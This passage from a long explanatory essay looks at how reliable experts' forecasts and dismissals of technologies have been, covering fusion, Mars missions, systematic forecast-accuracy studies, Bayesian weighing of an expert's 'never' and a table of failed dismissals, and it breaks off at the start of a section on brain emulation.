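General Electric's forecast is the only one in the table that has held up. At the 1964 New York World's Fair, the company showed visitors a flash and a bang that it presented as fusion. A year later, according to ITER, it reviewed its own research and concluded that an economically successful fusion power station was unlikely in the foreseeable future. The company may have been more realistic because it had to decide whether to keep spending its own money.

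In a letter to Physics Today, a physicist with sixty years in the field recalled that when the programme was ten years old, the reactor was ten years away, when it was twenty years old, the reactor was twenty years away, and so on. He added that people used to tell the same joke about electric rocket engines, which now propel hundreds of spacecraft. Repeated missed deadlines are good evidence against the next predicted date, but they don't show that the machine will never work.

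The most celebrated fusion result so far came in December 2022 at the National Ignition Facility in California, which fires 192 laser beams at a peppercorn-sized capsule of fuel. The Long Now Foundation described it as the first human-made controlled reaction to produce more energy than it consumed, which is true only if "consumed" means the laser light that reached the target. That light carried 2.05 megajoules and the fusion released 3.15, about 1.5 times as much, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to make the light. A power station that turned 40 per cent of the fusion energy into electricity would have recovered about 1.3 megajoules, less than half of one per cent of what the lasers used.

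The facility also fires far too slowly for a power station. One such shot a day gives an average of 36 watts of heat, whereas a laser power station would need several shots a second. By 2025 the best shot had released 8.6 megajoules, impressive progress for a physics experiment, but a power station was still a long way off. Ignition itself came later than predicted. The facility's managers had planned to achieve it by 2012, and the inventor Danny Hillis had bet in 2010 that it would happen by the end of 2020.

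Much of the early delay was due to physics. A reactor has to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have come loose, at more than 100 million degrees without letting it touch the walls. In the 1950s physicists expected magnetic fields to do this fairly easily, but turbulence made the plasma leak out much faster than they had calculated. In 1997 the Joint European Torus in England, a ring-shaped magnetic machine, produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. Since then the remaining problems have increasingly been in engineering. A power station needs walls that survive years of neutron bombardment and a way to make tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that most designs burn.

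Supporters of fusion often blame a lack of money, which probably prolonged the wait but can't explain why the forecasts of the 1950s were wrong. In 1976 the US energy research agency estimated that a crash programme, its fastest schedule, could have a demonstration reactor running around 1990, while a flat budget would never produce one. Congress chose to spend much less than the crash programme required. But even the 1990 date, estimated by people who wanted the money, was fifteen years later than Bhabha's.

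As of December 2026, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. ITER, the large international reactor under construction in southern France, is due to begin burning deuterium and tritium in 2039 under its 2024 schedule, and it will not generate electricity. Private companies promise much earlier dates. Helion, for example, has a contract to supply Microsoft from 2028.

### People on Mars

In July 1965 I. M. Levitt, the director of a planetarium in Philadelphia, told an audience in Buffalo that the United States might land people on the Moon in 1969, two years ahead of the official target, because tests of the giant F-1 rocket engine were going so well. The first landing did take place in 1969. In the same talk he predicted that by 1976 a person would be on Mars and ships with nuclear engines would be travelling between Earth and the Moon.

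Levitt knew no less about the astronomy of Mars than of the Moon, but only his Moon forecast described a project that already had a budget, a design and engines on the test stand. He also spoke of photographing Mars through an entire "growing season". That same month, the Mariner 4 probe sent back pictures of a cratered desert and measurements showing that the air was less than a hundredth as dense as Earth's. Landing a heavy ship would therefore be much harder than designers had assumed.

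Wernher von Braun, who led the development of the V-2 and later the Saturn V, became more optimistic over time, unlike most forecasters. In a 1954 magazine article, he wrote that it would be a century or more before people were ready to go to Mars. In August 1969, two weeks after the first Moon landing, he presented the government with a plan for two nuclear-powered ships to leave in November 1981 and reach Mars in August 1982, thirteen years after his presentation. The shorter estimate partly reflected what he had learned from Apollo, but he was also proposing a programme, which needed a date within politicians' lifetimes.

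Von Braun's proposal for a Mars expedition was turned down. NASA's share of federal spending fell from a peak of more than 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent by the mid-1970s. President Nixon approved a reusable shuttle for flights into Earth orbit, and in 1973 the government cancelled the nuclear engine that von Braun's ships needed. When the first President Bush proposed a Mars expedition again in 1989, NASA's cost estimate was roughly $500 billion over several decades, and Congress lost interest. In 2016 Elon Musk hoped to send the first crew in 2024, but nobody has gone to Mars yet.

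The obstacle was engineering, not physics. A ship in low Earth orbit has to gain about 3.6 kilometres per second to reach Mars, against 3.1 for the Moon, so by the rocket equation the outward journey takes only slightly more fuel per tonne. The engineering is much harder because the mission lasts much longer. Apollo 11 kept three people alive for eight days, while a typical Mars mission would take about two and a half years. A crew of four would therefore need about 150 times as many person-days of food, air and water, and could not turn back if something broke. They would also need a lander that would probably weigh twenty tonnes or more, and the heaviest vehicle anyone has landed on Mars weighs about one tonne.

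Engineers might have solved these problems by the 1980s with Apollo's budget, or they might have discovered that von Braun's date was unachievable. We can't tell, because the money stopped first. Richard Woolley thought nobody would pay for such a voyage. He was proved wrong about the Moon within a few years, but he has been right about Mars for more than half a century, mainly because the United States had already beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon and no later president had an equally strong reason to spend so much.

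The supersonic airliner is a clearer case of weak demand, because it was built. Concorde began carrying passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound in 1976. American officials had earlier forecast a market for hundreds of supersonic airliners, but only fourteen Concordes entered airline service. They burned too much fuel, and their sonic boom kept them from flying at full speed over most land. The last one retired in 2003.

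### What a law can settle

The wording of a dismissal is a poor guide to its strength. McGrath and Solter called cloning by simple transfer "biologically impossible", which sounds like a law of nature, but their evidence came from one operation on mouse eggs. Dismissals of perpetual motion rest on the conservation of energy, which applies to a machine whatever its design, so a critic can reject a new machine without knowing whether it uses weights, magnets or batteries. A critic who says that no present method works may be just as right at the time, but has to look again whenever somebody brings a new method.

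No comparable law predicts when a possible machine will be built. The Sun gave fusion perhaps the best existence proof of any technology, yet specialists were still wrong by at least half a century about when fusion power would arrive. The Sun confines its plasma with its own gravity, so it was never evidence of how long engineers would need to confine plasma with magnets.

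## How often experts are wrong when forecasts are counted systematically

A collection of failed predictions can't show how often experts are wrong, because it leaves out the predictions that were right. If experts called 1,000 proposed inventions impossible and 50 have since arrived, the experts were right 95 per cent of the time, but a book of those 50 statements would contain only errors. The book would be identical if experts had made 100 such predictions and been wrong half the time, or 100,000 and been wrong once in 2,000.

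A list of successful inventions can't show how often experts are wrong when they dismiss an idea. Suppose a historian looks at 100 machines that exist and finds that experts had dismissed 60 of them. Experts dismissed 60 per cent of these successes, but the share of their dismissals that were wrong also depends on how many dismissed ideas failed. If 60 failed, half the dismissals were wrong, whereas if 5,940 failed, one per cent were.

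A collection of correct dismissals is as selective as a collection of incorrect ones. Muehlhauser (2019) complains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that most arguments on both sides rest on a few hand-picked examples. Choosing forecasts by a rule and scoring all of them avoids this problem. Several researchers have done this, but they mostly counted predictions that something would happen, not that it wouldn't.

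### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges from industry and universities rate each forecast on a scale of 1 (remarkable and came true), 2 (good and came true), 3 ("not yet"), 4 (simply wrong) and 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45 per cent had an average rating of 2 or better, which Albright counted as accurate.

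About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, including those on business computing and satellite broadcasts to homes. In every other field, about half or fewer were right. The judges gave their worst ratings to forecasts of human hibernation, cheap missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining.

Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than their results justified. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, infers their confidence from a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 are probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent, so they must have given each of the main hundred innovations more than 83 per cent. They were too optimistic, whereas books of bad predictions collect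 the opposite mistake. Someone who knew nothing about technology and answered "not by 2000" to all hundred would have been right about 55 times, though "not by 2000" is a much weaker claim than "never".

The score is rough, partly because some forecasts, such as one about new techniques for keeping fit, were so vague that the judges disagreed widely. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same innovations, so we can't tell how hard they were to predict. Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future in the book, although their list of "very likely" innovations is hard to read as anything but predictions.

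*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from the period of Newcomb and Millikan with what happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise helped only slightly, if at all, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference. Predictions that things would stay as they were did about as well as predictions of change. Sceptics therefore had no clear advantage over enthusiasts, although someone could predict that people would keep using horses without claiming that a car was impossible to build.

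### Technology forecasts by the thousand

The largest American count began at the Department of Defense, which wanted to know which forecasting methods to trust. In 2012 Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consulting firm, reported on 2,092 forecasts that were specific enough to check, taken from 300 documents. According to New Space Economy's summary, *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team managed to verify 1,055 of them. The forecasts it could not verify, about half of the total, might have scored differently.

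Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of about 300 forecasts from an earlier stage of the same work and found that only two affected accuracy. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and forecasts based on numerical data were more accurate than those based on judgement. Both patterns held in the larger count of 2012. But among the first 300, the events that experts predicted were the most likely to have happened at some point. Fye and colleagues concluded that expert opinion is best for predicting whether something will happen, and numerical methods are best for predicting when.

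A follow-up study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), complicates that conclusion. It checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects including population and the economy as well as technology. A forecast succeeded if its date was off by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

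| Basis of the forecast | Number checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| Trends described in words | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert panels | 61 | 16% |
| Random guess, as Mullins estimated it | – | 21% |

On this evidence, the expert panels did worse than guessing, though the difference could be due to chance. They were also poor at predicting whether an event would happen at all. Excluding extreme outliers, about a third of the events they predicted had happened by the time of the study, compared with two-thirds of those predicted from numerical trends.

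Nearly all the panel forecasts, however, came from one 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, so the table shows how one group of experts did, not experts in general. Its forecasts were often hard to interpret. One expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but the American army had introduced the bazooka in 1942. The panel also had harder questions, because many of the numerical forecasts were about the growth of cities, which changes more steadily than technology. The results in the table therefore reflect both the quality of each method and the difficulty of its questions.

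The numbers don't support Mullins's conclusion that every method beats guessing. The test checked whether the data ruled out a method being at least as good as a guess. The data didn't rule this out for any method, even the panels, but that doesn't show that the methods are better than guessing. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, also isn't convinced by its estimate of a random guess.

Like Fye and colleagues, Mullins found that forecasters were as likely to name a date too early as too late. But Mullins could measure timing errors only for events that had happened. If somebody predicted an event for 1990 and it still hasn't occurred, the error can't be measured yet, though it may turn out to be the largest of all. Leaving out these errors makes forecasters look less optimistic than they were.

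### Japan's record of long delays

Since 1971 the Japanese government has asked experts about every five years when they expect hundreds of developments in science and technology. It uses the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. Panels of specialists checked the surveys of 1971 to 1992, the largest of which covered 1,149 topics, and found that about 70 per cent of the developments had come about at least in part (Yokoo 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*).

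The success rate depends heavily on whether partial successes count. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), from Japan's Institute for Future Engineering, breaks down the outcomes about twenty years after each survey, and only 10 to 28 per cent of the topics seem to have been fully realized. The institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) rechecked 1,596 topics from the surveys of the 1990s and again found that about 70 per cent had been realized at least in part.

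These surveys also show how often experts were too pessimistic. Yokoo reports that 20 to 30 per cent of the developments that experts had predicted for later than the date of the check had already arrived, at least in part. The share was much higher in the life sciences. In 1992 the experts placed 46 developments in that field after 2010, and by the end of 2009 the assessors counted 29 of them as fully or partly achieved. In energy and in space, only one or two had come early. The survey published in 1997 put the cloning of livestock from body cells in 2015. The experts had filled in their questionnaires just before an Edinburgh team announced that it had cloned Dolly the sheep this way.

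But the assessors scored generously. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the 1992 survey that arrived more than five years early, and every one was only a partial success. As of 2009, they included explaining the link between thought and neural activity, and building artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's way of thinking. Few neuroscientists would have said then that either was close to done. A stricter count would put the share of early arrivals well below 20 to 30 per cent.

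For other topics, the expected date kept moving later. The 1977 survey expected that by 1993 there would be a way to stop cancers from spreading. Each of the next three surveys gave a later date, always fifteen to twenty-one years ahead, and the survey of 2009–10 expected the technique by 2023. The experts underestimated the difficulty of stopping cancers from spreading but overestimated the difficulty of cloning, so a rule such as halving every biologist's estimate would have failed about as often as it worked.

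### Futurists and AI forecasters

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested forecasters without waiting for the outcome by comparing several decades of predictions about human-level AI. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and many people in both groups predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years after they made their forecast. If experts disagree by decades, most of them must be wrong by decades, whatever happens. Such disagreement shows that their method is unreliable, but not whether they are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

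Comparisons of forecasts depend on whose predictions survive. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the individual AI forecasts in one collection came from three sources: the founders of the field, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The collection omits researchers who never named a date because they thought the question premature.

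The economist Tyler Cowen asked how good past thinkers were at prediction, and warned against choosing only those famous for getting big things right. Karnofsky took up the challenge in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* and concluded that their record seems fine. The programmer Dan Luu scored a different set of futurists and reached a much harsher verdict. Luu found many of the futurist Alvin Toffler's predictions too vague to score, and gave the software engineer Steve Yegge a score of 50 per cent.

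Luu's highest score, 100 per cent, went to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly made very conservative predictions and bet against other people's bad predictions. This is a sensible way to bet, but it doesn't show that Caplan can tell a feasible machine from an infeasible one, because most bold proposals fail and anyone who rejects enough of them will usually be right. A sceptic's success rate means little unless we also know how many of the proposals were plausible.

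### Political events that experts called impossible

For the research behind his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists to put probabilities on the possible answers to precise questions, such as whether a country's governing party would keep its majority. The statistician Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that about 15 per cent of the events these experts gave no chance did happen, and about 25 per cent of those they called certain did not.

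Tetlock's questions avoided most of the faults of the technology studies. As Muehlhauser points out, the possible answers covered every outcome without overlapping, so Tetlock knew how well random guessing would have done. The experts also knew that someone would check their forecasts, whereas in most of the technology exercises Muehlhauser found, nobody involved seems to have checked them afterward.

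The 15 per cent error rate may still be a poor guide to engineering. Most of the book's results concern questions that closed after one to five years. An engineer's prediction of "never" has no end date, so it has many more chances to be proved wrong as later engineers try again with better materials and knowledge of earlier failures. However, engineers can also use physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, that are more reliable than any law of politics. An engineer who applies such a law correctly should be wrong far less than 15 per cent of the time. The figure is most relevant when an expert is very sure but has no such law to rely on.

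### What a count of "never" would need

None of these studies drew its sample from experts' statements that something couldn't be built. A researcher doing so would have to choose the statements without knowing the outcomes, for example by taking every one in certain journals over certain years, and keep those that nobody has yet refuted. Besides the details needed to score each prediction, the researcher would have to record the expert's reason, so that misapplied laws of physics are counted separately from guesses about cost. The sample would also have to be large, because if 10 out of 200 such predictions failed, the true failure rate could easily be anywhere from 2 to 9 per cent.

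The Japanese surveys may already contain much of the data needed to count how often an expert's "never" fails. NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), from the government's science-policy institute, let respondents answer "will not be realized" and has a section on the topics that often received that answer. The Institute for Future Engineering later rechecked topics from the same survey, so somebody could match those answers to its findings. The result would probably still overstate the failure rate, because the organisers were looking for developments that might plausibly arrive within thirty years and had no reason to ask about impossibilities such as perpetual motion.

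### How far an expert's "never" should move a probability

Even without a measured error rate, we can work out what different rates would imply. Suppose someone thinks a technology has a 40 per cent chance of arriving within a century, and then an expert says it never will. Of 1,000 such technologies, 400 would arrive and 600 wouldn't. Assume that experts say "never" about 80 per cent of the 600. How much the expert's opinion should change the 40 per cent estimate then depends on how often experts also say "never" about the 400 that will arrive.

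| | Careful expert | Hasty expert |
|---|---|---|
| "Never" about the 400 that will arrive | 10%, or 40 | 40%, or 160 |
| "Never" about the 600 that won't | 80%, or 480 | 80%, or 480 |
| Total | 520 | 640 |
| Share of "nevers" that are wrong | 7.7% | 25% |

The careful expert's "never" should lower the probability from 40 per cent to about 8, and the hasty expert's to 25. Both rates are assumptions, but the results are plausible. They fall on either side of Tetlock's 15 per cent, and the higher one is close to the Japanese figure for early arrivals. The hasty expert's "never" is still useful evidence, although that expert dismissed 160 technologies that later arrived.

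The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 40 per cent chance is odds of 2 to 3. Hearing "never" multiplies the odds by the rate at which the expert says it about technologies that will arrive, divided by the rate for those that won't:

new odds = old odds × P("never" if it will arrive) / P("never" if it won't)

The multiplier for the careful expert is 0.1/0.8, or one eighth, which gives odds of 1 to 12. For the hasty expert it is one half, which gives odds of 1 to 3. If the technology had a 5 per cent chance to begin with, the careful expert's opinion would lower it to about 0.7 per cent and the hasty expert's to about 2.6 per cent.

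An expert who says "never" about 80 per cent of ideas, whether or not they turn out to work, has a multiplier of one, so the opinion should not change the estimate. For a dismissal to count in a technology's favour, experts would have to dismiss a larger share of the ideas that work than of the ideas that don't, and none of these studies found that they do. A long list of failed dismissals is a reason to move the multiplier closer to one, but not past it.

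A second expert's opinion should lower the probability further only if it rests on separate reasoning. Two careful experts who reached "never" through separate reasoning would bring the odds down to 1 to 96, or about one per cent. If both are assuming the same design, the odds stay close to 1 to 12. In 1933, a dozen physicists who all had proton beams in mind would have provided little better evidence about nuclear power than Rutherford alone.

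## What the failed judgements have in common

An expert's dismissal of a technology deserves more weight when the reasoning behind it is good, so it helps to know how mistaken dismissals went wrong. The table compares nine that later events disproved.

| Who and when | Claim | What it rested on | Worked in the field? | Existence proof known? | What overturned it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
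| LeConte, 1888 | No true flying machine | Engines heavier than muscle for the same power | No | Birds | Wright Flyer, 1903 | 15 |
| Newcomb, 1901 | No machine able to carry a person with the materials of the day | Scaled copies of one design | No | Birds | Wright Flyer, 1903 | 2 |
| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | No flight for fifty years | A glider with too little lift | Yes | Birds | His own Flyer, 1903 | 2 |
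| Bickerton, 1926 | No shot could reach the Moon | Energy in a gram of explosive | No | None | Luna 2, 1959 | 33 |
| Rutherford, 1933 | No useful power from splitting atoms | Waste of energy in proton beams | Yes | Partly: radium and the Sun | Chicago reactor, 1942 | 9 |
| Bush, 1945 | No precise 3,000-mile rocket for "a very long period" | Nobody knew how to build one | Partly: he ran wartime research | None at that range | Soviet missile, 1957 | 12 |
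| De Forest, 1957 | No crewed voyage to the Moon, ever | No technical reason given | No | None | Apollo 11, 1969 | 12 |
| McGrath and Solter, 1984 | No cloning of mammals by simple nuclear transfer | Failures with fertilised mouse eggs | Yes | Partly: frogs from tadpole cells | Dolly, 1996 | 12 |
| Hut, 1997 | Perhaps a hundred years until a computer wins at Go | The programs of the day | No: an astrophysicist who played Go | Human players | AlphaGo, 2016 | 19 |

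The median wait was twelve years, but this does not show how long dismissals typically last, because a prediction could enter the table only after it had failed. One made in 1997, for example, had to fail within 29 years to be included. Compilers also favour quick refutations because they make better stories. Some rows count as failures only by a loose standard. Hut said only "may", and some newspapers reported that Rutherford limited his claim to the means then available.

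### A design taken for granted

Six of the nine arguments depended on an assumed design, all but those of Wilbur Wright, Bush and de Forest. *Profiles of the Future* (Clarke, 1962) collects similar cases and quotes the astronomer William Pickering on aeroplanes a few years after the Wrights first flew. Pickering reasoned that the power an aeroplane needs rises with the cube of its speed. If 30 horsepower gave 40 miles an hour, then 100 miles an hour would take (100/40)³ times as much, or about 470 horsepower. He saw no hope of aeroplanes racing against trains or cars "with our present devices".

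The cube rule is roughly right for a single machine flown at increasing speeds, but designers built new machines with fewer struts and wires and smoother bodies. In 1913 a French monoplane passed 120 miles an hour on 160 horsepower. By Pickering's rule, it would have needed about 800.

Lord Cherwell's speech against long-range rockets in May 1945 took the cargo for granted. According to Clarke, he correctly worked out for the House of Lords that such a rocket would be more than 90 per cent fuel and could carry very little, and let his listeners conclude that it would be useless. With ordinary explosives, it would have been. Three months later a single five-ton bomb destroyed a city. A rocket able to carry that bomb between continents would weigh about 200 tons, against 14 for a V-2. The Americans largely gave up on long-range rockets for several years, while the Soviet Union went ahead and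 built one. (Cherwell advised Churchill on the secret bomb project, so he knew what his argument left out and could hardly have told the House.)

A dismissal that assumes a particular design can still be right. General Electric dismissed fusion power in the 1960s based on the machines it knew about, and nobody has yet found a design that proves the company wrong.

### Nerve and imagination

Clarke divided the mistakes into two kinds. In a *failure of nerve*, the critic has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept the conclusion they point to. In a *failure of imagination*, the critic reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital one that is still undiscovered. Clarke thought failures of nerve were more common and more blameworthy, and called them a type of cowardice.

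Newcomb is one of Clarke's main examples of lost nerve, because Chanute and others had already published the basic facts of aeronautics. But Clarke also says that Newcomb did not understand aerodynamics, and courage would not have given him that knowledge. J. W. Campbell also lacked knowledge he needed when he calculated that a Moon rocket would have to weigh a million tons for each pound of payload. Clarke points out that Campbell could have found much better assumptions in Goddard's treatise, which the Smithsonian had published two decades earlier. Both men seem to have neglected the specialists' work, which is a more ordinary fault than lost nerve. De Forest fits Clarke's description better, since he outlined the whole voyage to the Moon and still ruled it out.

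Clarke's modern example of failed imagination is Rutherford, and his older one is the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that astronomers could never know the chemical composition of the heavenly bodies. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff identified sodium in the Sun with a spectroscope, an instrument that spreads light into its colours, where each element leaves its own pattern of lines. Clarke is too generous when he excuses Comte on the grounds that nobody could have imagined the spectroscope. Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in sunlight by 1815, and in 1826 Henry Fox Talbot suggested using the colours of a flame to detect the substances in it. Part of the answer was already in print, as Ida Noddack's suggestion about uranium was in 1934, so it is hard to separate undiscovered facts sharply from neglected ones.

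The distinction still helps show what a critic could have done better. Newcomb could have looked up engine weights in 1901, but fission was still undiscovered in 1933, so Rutherford could at most have left more room for reactions nobody had seen. The labels are much easier to apply afterwards, though. In 1989 a supporter of cold fusion could have accused its critics of losing their nerve, and Clarke's definition would not have helped anyone decide whether the charge was fair.

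### Clarke's law and Asimov's exception

Clarke concluded from Rutherford's mistake that the acknowledged master of a field is not the best guide to its future, because too much knowledge "can clog the wheels of imagination". He turned this into a law that a distinguished but elderly scientist is "almost certainly right" when he says something is possible and "very probably wrong" when he says it is impossible.

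Clarke defined "elderly" as over thirty in physics, mathematics and astronautics. That covers nearly every well-known physicist, so he can't have meant the age limit very seriously. Richard Woolley was 29, just under the limit, when he dismissed spaceflight in *Nature*.

The half of Clarke's law about impossibility generalises from failures that Clarke picked out, and no systematic count supports "very probably". The half about possibility is much safer, but mainly because an undated claim that something is possible can never fail. Clarke's forecasts did less well when he gave dates. In an article published by Caltech in about 1970, he expected ultra-intelligent machines "probably" by 2001, and within ten years a home console that would make the printed newspaper extinct. The console was a good description of a computer on the internet, but his date was about fifteen years too early. Even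 the undated half has exceptions, such as cold fusion, which Clarke believed in after Martin Fleischmann, a distinguished chemist in his early sixties, announced it.

Isaac Asimov, the biochemist and science-fiction writer, had called many things impossible himself and wondered whether Clarke had him in mind. He answered in a magazine essay in February 1977, which the blog post *Asimov's Corollary* (2025) quotes at length. Asimov thought that distinguished elderly scientists who denounce an idea are probably right after all if the public takes up the idea and supports it "with great fervor and emotion", because people believe what comforts them and few have learned to weigh evidence.

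This works for perpetual motion, and fairly well for cold fusion. It fails for Goddard's Moon rocket, which had plenty of public enthusiasm. It gives no answer for most of the table, because there was no popular movement behind ideas such as moving nuclei between mouse eggs. The post applies the corollary to claims that vaccines cause autism, that mobile phones cause cancer and that climate change is a hoax. Those disputes concern what existing evidence supports, and scientists are more reliable on such questions than when they predict what others will fail to invent.

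### What no law forbids

The physicist David Deutsch has a stricter test for claims of impossibility. In *Constructor Theory* (2012), he calls a physical change possible if no law of nature limits how accurately something could bring it about, short of perfection. He argues that people with the right knowledge can achieve anything possible in this sense. If some obstacle would remain whatever anyone learned, the fact that it must always remain would itself be a law of nature, and the change would be impossible. Ignorance and lack of money don't count as such obstacles, because people can overcome both.

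The essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* admits that this can look like a tautology, since it seems to say only that people can solve a problem if they know how. It replies that the claim has content because it denies that there is any barrier besides the laws of physics. That denial is substantial, but the argument for it counts every permanent obstacle as a law, including ones nobody has discovered. An engineer would therefore need to know all the relevant laws before using the argument to show that a particular machine is possible.

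Deutsch's claim also gives no dates. According to the reader's notes *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, he applies it to changes that have to happen "in a given time with given resources". But the timing still depends on when people acquire the necessary knowledge, which no law determines. Deutsch accepts that something possible may never happen. Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer, in the 1830s. No law forbids it, and engineers have long known how such a machine would work, but nobody has built a complete one.

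Clarke made a bolder claim, that people will achieve anything theoretically possible "if it is desired greatly enough". Any failure can be explained by saying that people didn't want the thing enough, so the claim isn't really a forecast. For example, a believer in Clarke's rule could say that nobody has landed on Mars because Congress hasn't wanted it enough.

Deutsch's argument is more useful for testing critics' claims. He holds that a valid argument for impossibility must ultimately rely on some law of nature, and he compares two explanations of why a perpetual motion machine won't run: it would break a conservation law, and a certain axle exerts too little torque on the wheel. Both are true, but an inventor who hears only the second may waste years on a better axle. Most of the arguments in the table were like the second explanation, because they identified a problem with a particular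 method. Rutherford's proton beams did waste their energy, and McGrath and Solter's mouse eggs did stop developing, but neither fact ruled out a different method.

In a 1909 deposition reprinted in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, Wilbur Wright recalled that people used flight as "the standard of impossibility" and would say of a hopeless task that a man might as well try to fly. The brothers came to believe that people could learn to fly because thousands of very different creatures already did, among them insects, fish, reptiles, birds and mammals. LeConte had taken the heaviest bird as a limit. Wilbur's argument from nature is better because the variety of fliers suggests that flight doesn't depend on one special structure.

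But existence proofs don't explain how long the dismissals in the table lasted. De Forest's "never" about a voyage to the Moon was proved wrong after twelve years, although there was no existence proof for such a voyage. Hut's estimate for Go lasted nineteen years, even though millions of people already played the game.

### Insiders and outsiders

Newcomb, Pickering, Campbell and Woolley were all astronomers judging engineering, and Clarke remarked that astronomers have "an appalling record as prophets". This suggests that outsiders are worse judges than specialists, although Clarke blamed specialists in his law. Five of the speakers or teams in the table were outsiders, three were insiders and Bush was somewhere in between. These counts aren't enough to show which group judges worse, because nobody knows how many outsiders and insiders made dismissals overall. Astronomers may appear so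 often because editors asked them about aircraft and rockets.

Enrico Fermi and Wilbur Wright show that even insiders can be too pessimistic about their own work. Early in February 1939, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at ten per cent. Szilard recalls in his *Reminiscences* that he borrowed $2,000 from an inventor, rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March, working with Walter Zinn at Columbia, found the necessary neutrons in one afternoon.

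*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an essay on the website of the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks what physical argument Fermi could have had for his first reaction, "Nuts!" It concludes that even a renowned expert's first intuition is often a poor guide to drastic change. That may be so, but Fermi's ten per cent estimate is weak evidence for it, since events with a ten per cent chance do happen. The essay replies to such defences that people can always find plausible arguments against things that are true. But people can also find plausible arguments for things that are false, as Fermi and Szilard did later in 1939. Within months of disagreeing about the whole idea of a chain reaction, they both inferred from an experiment that uranium in ordinary water would sustain one. The physicist George Placzek told them they were wrong, because the water absorbed too many neutrons,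 and using less of it would make the uranium absorb more.

Wilbur Wright's forecast exists in three versions. He told his Paris audience in 1908 that he had said fifty years. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another account, in which he predicted that people would fly some day but that it would "not be within our lifetime". Orville later remembered him saying a thousand years. The first two roughly agree, since Wilbur was 34 when he made the forecast, and the third was probably exaggerated in retelling. According to his biographer Fred C. Kelly, Orville also came to think that the bad results of 1901 had been encouraging in a way, because they meant that the brothers needed more knowledge, not that flight was impossible.

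The insiders' main advantage seems to have been that they kept experimenting. The Wrights were testing wing shapes within months of Wilbur's remark. Fermi set up his own search for neutrons, and McGrath and Solter were questioning their procedure in print within two years. Among the outsiders, Newcomb was more pessimistic in 1906 than in 1903, and Woolley had hardly softened after twenty years. De Forest changed his mind in under three years, but only after the Soviet Union had hit the Moon with a probe.

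### Questions to put to a dismissal

It usually helps to ask first which law the critic relies on, and whether it covers every possible machine, as the conservation of energy does. Bickerton misapplied that law and the *New York Times* misapplied the law of action and reaction, so the critic's reasoning from the law needs checking too. Even when that reasoning is sound, another premise can be false. Clarke imagines telling a scientist of about 1890 that two pieces of a certain metal will explode if someone brings them together suddenly. The scientist would correctly answer that the energy has to come from somewhere, but would then rule out only the sources known at the time, such as chemical reactions and coiled springs, and that list was incomplete.

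If no law settles the matter, the next step is to check whether anyone has proposed a design the argument doesn't cover. Bell had suggested one to Newcomb, and Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction soon after Rutherford's speech. Willadsen was already trying different eggs the year McGrath and Solter published. Critics of cold fusion had a stronger case, because the missing neutrons counted against any apparatus said to get its heat from ordinary fusion.

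The variety of the failed attempts matters more than their number, which is why McGrath and Solter's finding that a mouse needs genes from both parents outlasted their conclusion about cloning. The size of the shortfall and how fast it is shrinking also matter. LeConte's argument depended on the weight of engines, which was soon falling fast. A shrinking gap is a good reason to doubt that a technology will never arrive, but fusion researchers have been narrowing their gap since the 1950s and still can't build a power station. For a project as expensive as Apollo, it may be more useful to ask who will pay for it.

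These questions work poorly for some cases. De Forest offered no argument to examine, so the questions can only show that his opinion carried little weight. Wilbur Wright knew of no law against flight and was already working on a better design. He misjudged how quickly two people could fill the gaps in what they knew, and he could not have used these questions to work out that it would take about a year. General Electric's forecast has held for sixty years, even though it cited no law and rested on the machines of the 1960s, much as the failed dismissals rested on the machines of their day. The company did make its forecast safer by limiting it to the foreseeable future.

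## Brain emulation: what experts have predicted and where the work stands

The neuroscientists best known for doubting whole brain emulation expect it to take centuries or longer, but they don't claim that a law of nature forbids it. Nobody alive today will see most of these predictions settled. Enthusiasts have named much earlier dates, two of which have already passed.

### What emulation requires

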